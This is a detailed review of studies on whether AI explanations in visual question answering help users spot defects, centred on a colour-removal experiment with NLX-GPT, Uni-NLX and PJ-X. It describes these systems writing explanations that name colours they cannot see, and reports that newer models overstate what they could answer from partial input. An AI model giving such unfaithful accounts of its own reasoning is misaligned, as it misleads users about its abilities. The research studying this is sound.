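For each item, participants first judged whether the answer was correct. They then rated statements about the system's recognition of colours, shapes and materials, its understanding of the scene and its overall competence. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and participants could also choose "I don't know". Each statement began "Based on the answer, I think that the AI". In Experiment X, participants also rated whether the explanation was fluent and whether it fitted the answer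 and the picture. One practice item asked what a girl in a photograph was doing, and the system answered "flying kite". Those two words alone give a reader almost no basis for rating colour recognition, and an explanation is supposed to provide one.

### The five hypotheses

Sieker and colleagues expected participants in Experiment A to lower their ratings of every ability by about the same amount. They expected participants in Experiment X to be able to see that the problem was with colour, and so to lower their ratings of colour recognition and overall competence while largely sparing the other abilities. They divided these expectations into five hypotheses.

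| Hypothesis | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| H1A | Without explanations, overall competence and all abilities get lower ratings in greyscale than in colour | Supported |
| H1X | With explanations, overall competence and colour recognition get lower ratings in greyscale, while the other abilities hold steadier | Not supported: all ratings fell |
| H2A | Without explanations, greyscale answers get similar ratings for every ability | Contradicted: colour recognition came out slightly lower |
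| H2X | With explanations, greyscale answers get a lower rating for colour recognition than for the other abilities | Weakly supported |
| H3 | In greyscale, explanations raise the rating of overall competence and lower the rating of colour recognition or leave it unchanged | First half supported, second half contradicted |

The support for H1A is no surprise, given that the greyscale answers were all wrong. In both experiments, most participants gave colour recognition the highest rating in the colour condition and the lowest in the greyscale condition. The failure of H1X is more informative because participants who read explanations rated the greyscale system lower on shapes, materials and scene understanding as well as colour, much as participants without explanations did.

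The other three hypotheses concern only the greyscale condition. Each cell in the table below gives the mean rating without explanations, then the mean rating with them.

| System and dataset | Colours | Shapes | Materials | Scene | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.94 → 2.62 | 1.97 → 2.61 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 2.11 → 2.82 | 2.16 → 2.61 | 1.91 → 2.21 |
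| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.71 → 2.32 | 1.87 → 2.29 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.74 → 2.32 | 1.83 → 2.23 | 1.60 → 1.88 |

All twenty means are higher with explanations, but none reaches 3, the midpoint of the scale. Participants therefore tended to disagree that the systems were competent or could recognise colours, though less firmly when they had read an explanation.

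Sieker and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test to check that such differences were not due to chance. The test ranks the ratings from two groups together to determine whether one group's ratings tend to be higher. The difference between the two experiments was significant for all five ratings. Even the weakest result, for colour recognition, had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The same test compared colour recognition with the other ratings within each experiment. Colour recognition was rated significantly lower than shapes, materials and scene understanding, both with and without explanations. Its rating didn't differ significantly from that of overall competence in either experiment (p = 0.52 without explanations and 0.73 with them).

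The result without explanations counts against H2A. People who saw only wrong answers already doubted the system's ability to recognise colour a little more than its other abilities, and Sieker and colleagues conclude that users could interpret wrong answers better than expected. This makes sense for a dataset with questions like "What color is the cube to the left of the ball?", where anyone who looks at the picture can see that the system has named the wrong colour.

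Participants rated colour recognition lower than the other abilities even without explanations, which also weakens the support for H2X. The ratings with explanations showed the difference the hypothesis predicts, but only an increase in that difference can be attributed to the explanations, and Sieker and colleagues judge that they added little. The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from NLX-GPT on CLEVR-X with explanations, where colours averaged 1.93 and shapes 2.95. For the same system on VQA-X, colours averaged 2.36, slightly more than materials or scene understanding, so a reader could not tell from those ratings that colour was the missing ability.

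The test of H3 is the most direct comparison because it compares the same wrong answers with and without explanations. Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to raise ratings of overall competence, since explanations can display a system's intact abilities. They did not expect the rating of colour recognition to rise, but it rose for every system. Under the predictions set out earlier for the four hypotheses about explanations, a rise in the rating of the defective ability counts against exposure and fits a halo effect better. Persuasion probably does not account for the rise, because the explanations did not lead participants to accept more of the wrong answers.

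### "What season is it?"

One photograph in the study shows grass and trees, with the question "What season is it?" Given the colour version, NLX-GPT answered "summer", "because the grass is green and the trees are casting shadows". Given the greyscale version, it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

The word "green" must have been a guess, because the picture was grey. Dryness could still have been visible, since pale grey grass may well look dry.

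A participant in Experiment X had the colour photograph and could check the explanation against it. The trees are green, as the explanation says, but the grass is green too, so calling it dry looks like a mistake. Green trees are also a strange reason for thinking that it is autumn. The participant might conclude that the system misjudged the condition of the grass, or that it does not know what trees look like in autumn. Another possibility is that the system failed to see that the grass was green. This is closest to the truth, but the correct colour of the trees in the same sentence is evidence against it. A participant could therefore understandably give the system some credit for recognising colour.

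It would still be a mistake, because a system that guesses colours may call trees "green" as readily as one that sees colour. To recognise the mistake, a participant would have to suspect that the system was guessing, and nothing on the screen suggested that it was.

The effect of removing colour is easier to see in the study's example from CLEVR-X. The question was "Are there more large yellow shiny objects than metal things?" From the colour picture, NLX-GPT correctly answered "no" and explained that there were no large yellow shiny things. From the greyscale picture, it answered "yes" and described a large yellow shiny cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube. A participant who looks for the yellow cylinder won't find it, and may well conclude that something is wrong with the system's colour vision. The system could have taken the word "yellow" from the question.

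Even so, an attentive participant might reasonably blame the system's counting or logic rather than the missing colour. One cylinder is not more than two spheres and a cube, so the explanation contradicts the answer whatever the colours are. The right answer would also be "no" for any picture, because "shiny" means metal in CLEVR, so large yellow shiny objects are always metal things themselves and can never outnumber them. The missing colour did lead the system to the wrong answer, since the two runs differed only in colour, but participants saw just one of the runs.

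### An automatic score that missed the difference

Developers of such systems mostly evaluate explanations automatically, by measuring how closely they resemble the reference explanations in the dataset. Sieker and colleagues checked one of these measures, BERTScore. It uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, so synonyms count as near matches, and identical texts score 1.

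The scores barely changed when the colour was removed. NLX-GPT's explanations on CLEVR-X scored 0.76 with colour pictures and 0.74 with greyscale ones, the largest gap. On VQA-X, the same system scored 0.72 in both conditions. Participants' ratings for the two conditions, however, were at opposite ends of the scale. The two explanations about the season suggest why the scores were so close. Both mention trees, grass and the colour green, and a measure of resemblance can detect little difference when the only problem is that some of the words don't fit the photograph.

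When Sammani and colleagues introduced NLX-GPT, they warned that text-similarity measures do not always reflect whether an explanation is true, and that a model may learn to answer "green" whenever a question concerns the colour of grass. They noted that such a model would go wrong on a picture of grey grass, which is similar to the input Sieker and colleagues later gave their system.

They proposed two further measures. In the first, a language model is given the question and the explanation and tries to work out the answer. This tests whether the explanation supports the answer, but the model isn't given the picture, so an invented explanation that fits the answer would score well. The second measures how much the system's explanations vary when it is asked the same question about several similar pictures. A system that writes about green grass every time would score badly, so this measure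 comes closer to detecting the guesswork in the greyscale condition.

Human evaluations by developers can miss defects for a different reason. When Park and colleagues asked judges to compare PJ-X's explanations with ones written by people, they used only cases in which the system had answered correctly. The judges therefore never rated its explanations of wrong answers, which matter most for spotting a defect.

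### The authors' interpretation and the study's limits

Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations improved participants' general opinion of the systems without making their mental model of them more accurate. They call this an illusion of competence. In their abstract they extend the finding to systems of any quality, but in the colour condition, where ratings were already high, explanations did not raise all of them.

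Sieker and colleagues find the result noteworthy because they had tried to make the test easy. Colour is a basic property, the participants could see the pictures, and systems trained on CLEVR-X learn to mention the properties that participants were rating. If people cannot use explanations to recognise such a simple defect, the researchers doubt that explanations will do better in applications with more complicated reasoning. Their worry is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. A defect in a harder task might be easier to notice if the system has no easy guess that would hide it.

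Sieker and colleagues think much of the problem comes from the systems' design, which favours fluent, human-sounding text. They want developers to put faithfulness before plausibility and to test explanations on users in detail instead of relying on automatic scores.

They acknowledge that three systems and two datasets are a narrow basis. They tried to include others, but some of the code was unavailable or would not run, and some developers could not supply their systems' outputs. PJ-X appears only with VQA-X because they could not reproduce its published results on CLEVR-X. All three systems were small and specialised even by the standards of 2024, so we cannot tell from the ratings how people would respond to a current general-purpose model's explanations. But Nemitz and colleagues found with their uncoloured drawings that the guessing has not disappeared.

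The other limits they list concern the defect itself. They removed colour only when the systems answered, after the systems had been trained in full colour. Users might find it harder to identify the defect in a system trained on grey pictures from the start. They also tested no other missing ability. They chose colour because it is easy to control and fairly separate from other visual properties, whereas changing an object's size, for instance, can also change how a system describes its position. Defects in judging size or layout might affect users' ratings differently.

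## What the colour experiment's figures support

Sieker and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations generally increase users' perceptions of a system's competence "regardless of its actual performance". Their appendix gives ratings for both right and wrong answers, so readers can check that claim. The percentages, gaps and averages across systems below are recalculated from their published figures. Each average weights the four pairings of system and dataset equally.

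### Participants still recognised the wrong answers

The table shows how participants judged the right answers, which came from colour pictures, and the wrong answers, which came from greyscale ones.

| Answers shown | Marked right | Unsure | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no explanations | 1,131 | 67 | 82 |
| Right answers, with explanations | 1,172 | 48 | 59 |
| Wrong answers, no explanations | 99 | 51 | 1,129 |
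| Wrong answers, with explanations | 86 | 36 | 1,157 |

With explanations, acceptance of right answers rose from 88.4 to 91.6 per cent, and acceptance of wrong answers fell from 7.7 to 6.7 per cent. H − F therefore rose from 0.81 to 0.85, and d' from 2.62 to 2.88. Palod and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but their participants could seldom check the answers. In the colour experiment, the pictures were on the screen, and acceptance of wrong answers did not increase.

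The slight improvement may be due to chance. Sieker and colleagues report a chi-squared test that found no significant difference between the two experiments, but its figures are inconsistent. A statistic of 2.36 with two degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.31, but they report 0.67, which would require four degrees of freedom. Repeating the test on the counts above gives p ≈ 0.15 for the wrong answers and p ≈ 0.02 for the right ones. Even the second result is weak evidence of a difference, because the test treats about 2,500 judgments by 160 people as independent.

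Participants also noticed that the explanations of wrong answers were bad. When asked whether the explanation was consistent with the image, they gave an average rating of 1.8 in the greyscale condition and 4.3 in the colour condition. So they rated the systems' abilities higher after reading explanations that they thought did not match the image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply fooled by good prose.

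Participants' fluency ratings are also odd. They averaged 4.3 in the colour condition and 3.4 in the greyscale condition, although the published examples from the two conditions read much alike. Some participants may have taken "fluent" to mean "makes sense". If they didn't, this looks like a reverse halo effect, in which participants rated the wording lower because the content was false.

### Right answers gained nothing on average

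The next table gives the mean rating of overall competence without explanations, then with them.

| System and dataset | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 4.47 → 4.52 | 1.68 → 2.13 | 2.79 → 2.39 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 4.28 → 4.56 | 1.91 → 2.21 | 2.37 → 2.35 |
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 4.66 → 4.38 | 1.64 → 1.96 | 3.02 → 2.42 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 4.50 → 3.71 | 1.60 → 1.88 | 2.90 → 1.83 |
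| Average | 4.48 → 4.29 | 1.71 → 2.04 | 2.77 → 2.25 |

When the answers were right, ratings were slightly higher with explanations than without them on the rendered scenes of CLEVR-X, but lower on the photographs of VQA-X. The phrase "regardless of its actual performance" is therefore too strong.

Of the five ratings in the colour condition, only overall competence differed significantly between the experiments (p = 0.00003). Sieker and colleagues present this as further support for their claim, but a p-value does not give the direction of a difference, and the average rating went down. The median dropped to 4 for PJ-X and stayed at 5 for the other three pairings.

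They do mention PJ-X's drop a little later in the appendix, and suspect that its two-stage design produces worse explanations. Participants agreed about the quality. They gave PJ-X's explanations of right answers 3.6 for consistency with the image, against 4.5 or 4.6 for the other systems. A poor explanation can evidently cost a system credit for a right answer, so the mere presence of a reason was not enough to impress people. PJ-X isn't the whole story, though, since NLX-GPT also lost 0.28 on VQA-X, where participants thought well of its explanations. (Ratings this close to 5 leave little room for a rise, so the colour condition is a poor place to look for a small benefit.)

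The last column supports a different conclusion from the one in the abstract. With explanations, the gap between the ratings of working and defective systems was about half a point smaller. Roughly two-thirds of that came from higher ratings for wrong answers and the rest from lower ratings for right ones. If PJ-X is left out, the gap still shrinks, from 2.73 to 2.39. The gap in ratings of colour recognition also shrinks, from 2.71 to 2.23. The means do not show how widely individual ratings were spread, which also affects how much harder it became to tell working systems from defective ones.

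### Colour stood out more in one dataset and less in the other

If explanations exposed the defect, they should leave colour recognition rated further below the other abilities, even where all the ratings rose. The first two columns of figures below give this gap for the wrong answers, calculated as the average rating of shapes, materials and scene understanding minus the rating of colour recognition.

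| System and dataset | Colour below the other three, no explanations | Colour below the other three, with explanations | Rise in colour rating | Average rise in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the colour condition, the colour rating was always within 0.16 of the average of the other three, so participants did not generally mark colour down.

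The CLEVR-X results give some support to the exposure hypothesis. Explanations made participants single out colour more, especially with NLX-GPT, even though they also rated colour recognition higher. On VQA-X the difference nearly vanished. Sieker and colleagues tested the ratings with all systems pooled, which averages out changes in opposite directions. NLX-GPT was used on both datasets and its results went in opposite directions, so its architecture can't explain the difference between them.

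The questions are a more likely cause of the difference between the datasets. Of the 64 CLEVR-X questions, 59 contained a colour term, compared with only three of the 64 VQA-X questions. If someone asks about large yellow objects, the explanation has to identify the yellow objects the system found, so a wrong colour describes something that is not in the picture. Colour is only one clue among several to what season it is, and the system can name a likely colour without detecting any.

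Photographs make that guess easy, because most things in them have a usual colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, measured how much a vision model's internal features reveal about the usual colour of an object in a greyscale picture. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten usual colours, and trained a simple classifier to predict the colour from the features. They tested it on kinds of object that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common colour would have been right 14 per cent of the time. With features from the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model, the classifier was right 51.8 per cent of the time on greyscale pictures and 80.6 per cent on colour ones. Its accuracy on both was lower with features from smaller versions.

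As a check, they also converted pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. The classifier could not recover the false colour, but it could still recover the usual one to some extent. This does not prove that a system uses information about the usual colour when it writes an explanation, but CLIP, which processes pictures for NLX-GPT, was among the five models that carried it. The boxes, spheres and cylinders of CLEVR-X have no usual colour, so a system must copy a colour from the question or more or less guess.

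This would account for the right-hand side of the table. On VQA-X, the explanations would often correctly name colours in the photograph, and participants raised their colour rating more than their other ratings. But the count of colour terms combines the colour and greyscale items, and the datasets differ in other ways. Notably, CLEVR-X explanations tend to list objects with all their properties. Each mean also rests on at most 320 ratings of 16 answers. The drops of 0.13 and 0.06 on VQA-X could easily be noise, while the increase of 0.49 for NLX-GPT on CLEVR-X is harder to dismiss. Sieker and colleagues put their data online, so somebody could test the difference between the datasets properly.

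### Why the ratings of wrong answers rose

A halo effect is the obvious candidate, since all five ratings rose. The appendix also has weak evidence that participants' ratings tended to move together. On VQA-X, the automatic measure BERTScore correlated weakly and about equally with each of the eight ratings participants gave in Experiment X (0.20 to 0.30). Sieker and colleagues attribute this to BERTScore missing distinctions that people make, but the same pattern would appear if people hardly made those distinctions.

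But the sizes of the increases do not fit a halo effect very well. Averaged over the four pairings, ratings rose by 0.65 for materials, 0.59 for shapes, 0.48 for scene understanding, 0.46 for colours and 0.34 for overall competence. If a better general impression had raised the specific ratings, one would expect the overall rating to rise at least as much as they did, but it rose least.

That order is better explained by users giving the AI fair credit for what its explanations got right. An explanation of a wrong answer can still name shapes and materials correctly, so it was reasonable for users to rate those two abilities higher and overall competence slightly higher. The higher rating for colour recognition was undeserved.

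The rating scale itself may have contributed. When wrong answers were shown without explanations, the median ratings for colour recognition and overall competence were both 1 in all four pairings. Participants could not give a rating below 1, so anything that made some of them less certain would raise the average. This limit also left very little room for the fall in the colour rating that the exposure hypothesis predicts.

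However, uncertainty alone does not explain these ratings. If explanations merely drew every rating towards the midpoint of the scale, a pull strong enough to raise the colour rating of the wrong answers from 1.74 to 2.20 would have lowered that of the right answers from 4.45 to about 3.92. It fell only to 4.43. PJ-X is an exception, because the same calculation predicts a rating of 3.80 for it, exactly what participants gave.

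Explanations may also have changed how many people gave a rating. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the published test statistics can be used to estimate how many ratings were missing. The Mann–Whitney test compares every rating in one set with every rating in another, and if the two sets hardly differ, its statistic is about half the number of pairs. Colour recognition and overall competence hardly differed in the greyscale condition. The statistics from those two tests suggest that about 19 per cent of the ratings were missing without explanations and about 12 per cent with them. If the missing ratings are the "I don't know" responses, part of the rise may come from people who would otherwise have given no opinion.

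The figures can be explained without a halo effect, although they don't rule one out. Most of the pattern could come from deserved credit for shapes and materials, undeserved credit for well-guessed colours, and a scale that left no room for lower ratings.

### What the design leaves open

The experiment included no correct answers from the greyscale system and no wrong answers from the intact one. If the intact system had miscounted yellow cylinders, participants might well have doubted its colour vision too, simply because the question mentioned yellow. Without such errors for comparison, we can't tell whether participants gave low colour ratings on CLEVR-X because they had diagnosed the fault or just because of how the questions were worded.

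The selection of items also excluded right answers from greyscale pictures. Someone who saw only such an answer would have no reason to suspect a defect, but a false colour in the explanation could reveal it. This case would have been the cleanest test of the exposure hypothesis.

The statements participants rated all referred to "the AI", but the items came from three systems, which had received colour in half the cases. A careful participant who remembered the earlier items would have concluded that the AI sometimes recognises colours and sometimes doesn't, and could sensibly have given a middling rating. Participants also rated each answer separately, so they never had to form a single view of the system. The study therefore measured impressions of single answers, and the mental model a user builds up of one stable system could be different.

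Experiments A and X differed in more than the explanations. They had different participants, and those in Experiment X rated the explanation itself before rating the system's abilities. Because they had just examined the explanation closely, they may have given it more weight than an ordinary user would. On the other hand, the statements still began "Based on the answer", and some participants may have taken this literally and ignored the explanation.

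The tiny p-values for the greyscale condition are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests assume independent ratings and each of the 160 participants rated 16 wrong answers. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.2, sixteen of them would contain about as much information as four independent ones. The p-value for colour recognition would then go from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to roughly 10⁻⁴, so the rise would still be statistically significant. But the twenty higher means are not separate confirmations, because they come from the same two groups of people.

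### Replications and newer systems

There seems to be no published replication of the colour experiment. As of December 2025, the ACL Anthology listed three papers from that year by its first author, Judith Sieker, on political questions with false premises, small language models' handling of conversational rules, and verbal fluency tests.

Among experiments on models, the one by Javadov and colleagues comes closest to the colour experiment, because they too removed part of the input and knew exactly what was missing. They also gave the models all the input and asked what they would have answered from each part alone. On the film task, the models' statements implied that 14.3 per cent of their answers had needed both the plot summary and the poster. When the experimenters removed one or the other, the figure was 38 per cent. Current models thus tend to overstate how well they could answer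 with less input, but no human participants read these statements, so the experiment cannot show how users would interpret them.

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations from newer vision-language models, citing the colour experiment as part of their motivation. Participants could not see the picture, as if they were blind users relying on an assistant, and judged only whether the answer was right. Everyone saw an explanation because the purpose was to test quality scores displayed beside it. The study had no answer-only group and collected no ratings of particular abilities, so it cannot confirm or contradict Sieker and colleagues' findings.

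It does offer a measure of how much evidence of failure such explanations contain. He and colleagues had GPT-4o break each explanation into yes-or-no questions about visual details and check these against the picture. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph was taken at noon, citing shadows and a clock on a building. Half of the details in its explanation passed. Across three models and three sets of questions, the share of details that passed was on average only 0.11 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On a set of questions about everyday photographs, the difference was 0.18 for LLaVA-v1.5, an older and weaker model, and 0.09 for GPT-4o.

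Sieker and colleagues' participants saw a far sharper contrast between the explanations of right and wrong answers, partly because the researchers chose items to produce it. If false details are as sparse in practice as He and colleagues found, users who can see the picture will have less to notice than these participants did.

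## Users who learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over many trials

Someone who uses one system every day may notice from the pattern of its mistakes that it keeps miscounting, even without reading any explanations. Participants in the colour experiment could not do this because their items came from several systems, with and without colour. The exposure hypothesis is harder to support when users see one system repeatedly, because the explanations must teach them something about the system's abilities that they would not learn, or would learn more slowly, from its results.

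### What people learn from results alone

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, each set on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. For the AI's scores, the researchers used language models of the time that they had chosen to match the other people's scores on each topic.

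Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to answer 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, and another person to answer 0.8 more. Those who got feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than people who had done equally well.

To find out whether workers distinguished between topics, Kelly and colleagues used a model from educational testing, in which an expected score depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. One version gave the AI a single perceived ability, and another gave it a separate one for each topic. The version with separate abilities predicted the workers' later estimates better, so the workers had noticed some strengths and weaknesses. But they assumed that an AI's abilities in different topics are much more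 strongly correlated than a person's. When the less accurate AI systems did worse than expected, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. In the last round, their estimates for the four topics were still too similar.

These workers saw no explanations, so users can treat a system's different abilities as a single ability even without them. The same assumption may explain why participants in the colour experiment who saw only wrong answers also rated the system low on shapes and materials.

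People make similar inferences from single answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments. In each, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one, with probabilities of 46 and 32 per cent as estimated by a model trained on the judgments.

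Vafa and his co-authors then compared these expectations with the answers of eight models, including GPT-4. GPT-4 matched expectations best when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally. It came last when overconfidence counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99 per cent sure before using the model, although all eight scores were then between 0.379 and 0.392. Llama 2, another model, correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but not one about which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. People who saw a correct answer to the first question had raised their expectations for the second.

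In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux studied people's expectations of AI performance using ChatGPT and 414 questions from an international school test. According to the summary in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), they found that people assume what is difficult for humans is also difficult for a language model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that, in practice, people cannot fully correct their misperceptions of an AI's capability. Users therefore still have much to learn from explanations.

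### Ranking four abilities with and without attention maps

*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) provides the most favourable evidence for explanations. The researchers tested whether attention maps help people learn which kinds of question a visual question-answering system handles well. One of their two models, SVQA, followed a leading design from 2017. The other, SOBERT, also used information about individual objects in the picture and processed the question with BERT, a language model. SOBERT was more accurate on all four types of question, but the types ranked in the same order of accuracy for both models.

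| Question type | SVQA accuracy | SOBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| Attributes, such as colour | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Objects | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Counting | 45.8% | 60.1% |

Forty people with little knowledge of AI took part in person, ten for each combination of model and presentation. Each saw 100 questions with their pictures, in 25 blocks of four, with one question of each type per block. The explanation groups saw the attention map first, rated how helpful it was, and then saw the model's answers. After each block, participants ranked the four questions by how well the model seemed to have understood them.

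Everyone, including the comparison groups, saw the model's top five answers, the probability of each, and a measure of the model's overall confidence. The experiment therefore shows what maps add to a display that already gives strong hints about when the model is unsure, not what they would add to an answer alone.

Alipour and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the model's true order of competence. They do not name the coefficient, but the usual one for rankings, Spearman's, works like this for four items:

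$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

Here d is the difference between an item's place in the participant's ranking and its true place. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Someone who swaps actions and attributes but gets the rest right has two items that are each one place off, so the score is 0.8.

| Model | Presentation | Final correlation | Steepest learning rate, per block |
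|---|---|---|---|
| SVQA | No maps | 0.757 | 0.0105 |
| SVQA | Maps | 0.805 | 0.0769 |
| SOBERT | No maps | 0.611 | 0.0253 |
| SOBERT | Maps | 0.921 | 0.0468 |

SOBERT's maps apparently made a large difference. A participant who saw 25 questions of each type would see SOBERT answer about 22 correctly for both actions and attributes, too close to tell which it did better. Participants who guessed the order of those two and ranked everything else correctly would average a Spearman correlation of 0.9, so the final correlation of 0.921 is about as high as anyone could expect.

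The result for SVQA is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between groups, compared with 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ for SOBERT. Alipour and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as significant for both models. They do not say whether they treated each person or each block as a separate observation. If they treated each block as one, the p-value for SOBERT overstates the evidence, as in the colour experiment.

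To describe how quickly people learned, the researchers fitted a curve to the correlation c after b blocks:

$$c = \alpha e^{-\beta b} + \delta$$

For someone who improves, α is negative. The curve starts at α + δ, rises steeply at first, and levels off towards δ, with β determining how soon. The learning rates in the table are the steepest slopes of the fitted curves. They were higher with maps for both models, but a steep slope can also reflect a lower start, which leaves more room to improve. The curve for SVQA with maps levels off at 0.808, so participants had learned about as much as they were going to. The curve for SOBERT with maps levels off at 1.0, but Alipour and colleagues had capped δ at that value because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The curve therefore does not establish that participants would eventually have ranked everything perfectly.

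The scoring also doesn't quite match the task, because participants ranked the four questions in front of them, but the researchers compared each ranking with the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Suppose the model counts two dogs correctly in one block but mistakes skiing for surfing. A participant who ranks counting above actions has judged that block correctly but gets a poor score. A high score therefore requires ranking by type of question, even when the answers in the block suggest a different order.

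### Predicting the next success or failure

Two years earlier, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had looked for a similar benefit and found none in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). They introduced 280 online workers to a visual question-answering model they called Vicki. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures, the first 50 for training and the last 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

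Vicki's answers followed patterns that people could learn. It often answered questions about colour with the most prominent colour in the picture, and it could call the grass blue in a picture without any grass. Workers who saw the right result after each training picture learned a good deal about these patterns. They predicted success or failure with accuracy 13.09 percentage points higher than the 62.66 per cent for workers without feedback. They predicted the exact answer with 51.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 21.27 per cent for workers without feedback.

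The explanations were two kinds of heat map and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. None made a significant difference, whether workers also got feedback, got none, or saw explanations only during training. The confidence chart is especially relevant because Alipour and colleagues gave their comparison groups similar information.

The heat-maps did contain information about Vicki's failures. A small neural network given the question and one kind of heat-map predicted those failures with 73.14 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent when given the picture's features instead. But the network had learned from two-thirds of a large public dataset, whereas workers had 50 examples. One worker complained that Vicki could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention in a footnote that when they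 tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, thought earlier experiments had weak controls. In several, including Chandrasekaran and colleagues', people saw an explanation of the same case they were predicting, which might give the answer away. This should make explanations look more useful than they are, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues' null result is more convincing. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, as Palod and colleagues later did, so that assuming the model was right would not help.

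Researchers recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and explained two classifiers to them. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal data whether someone earned over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour, predicted its output for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

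Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. LIME lists a few features of the case and weights each by how much it counted towards the prediction. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows small changes that would reverse the prediction. Composite combines the other four.

Two results stood out over 2,166 responses:

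- LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points, from an average of 70.74 per cent (p = 0.014).
- Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points, from an average of 63.13 per cent (p = 0.032).

The other effects ranged from a loss of 2.64 points to a gain of 7.36, and none was significant. Hase and Bansal split their results by type of data and type of test, which gave twenty comparisons. Even if no method worked, about one of the twenty would be expected to fall below p = 0.05, so two such results are modest evidence. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the explanations always came second, as in Hong and Roth's study, so practice could account for some of the gain.

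Their examples suggest that an explanation is more useful for predicting a model's judgment of an altered text when it covers words that remain in that text. The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had identified those two words as the main reasons for the positive judgment, which suggested that the judgment would not change. After seeing explanations from LIME or Prototype, students got five of six predictions right, up from three of six. For another review, Anchor's rule depended entirely on the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered version, which lacked that word.

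Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated, yet they improved accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points. Students' ratings of explanations did not predict whether they would get the next prediction right. In 640 film-review responses, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a small relationship is still possible.

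### Bad explanations can lower the judgment

Explanations can also make users think worse of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students a fake classifier that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. The researchers had fixed its accuracy at 95 or 70 per cent and drawn the explanations by hand as red boxes on the photographs. "Strong" explanations highlighted eyes, ears, snouts and paws, and "weak" ones highlighted background or nondescript patches of fur. A third of the students saw no explanations.

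Each student reviewed 40 labelled photographs. They then predicted whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new ones, shown without labels or explanations. The share they expected it to get right was one measure of perceived accuracy, and their direct estimate from 0 to 100 per cent was another.

On the first measure, students who had seen weak explanations rated the system significantly lower than students who had seen strong ones or none. On the second, their ratings were significantly lower only when compared with those of students who had seen none. The effect of weak explanations did not differ detectably between systems that were 95 and 70 per cent accurate. Strong explanations did not make the system seem more accurate than no explanations did.

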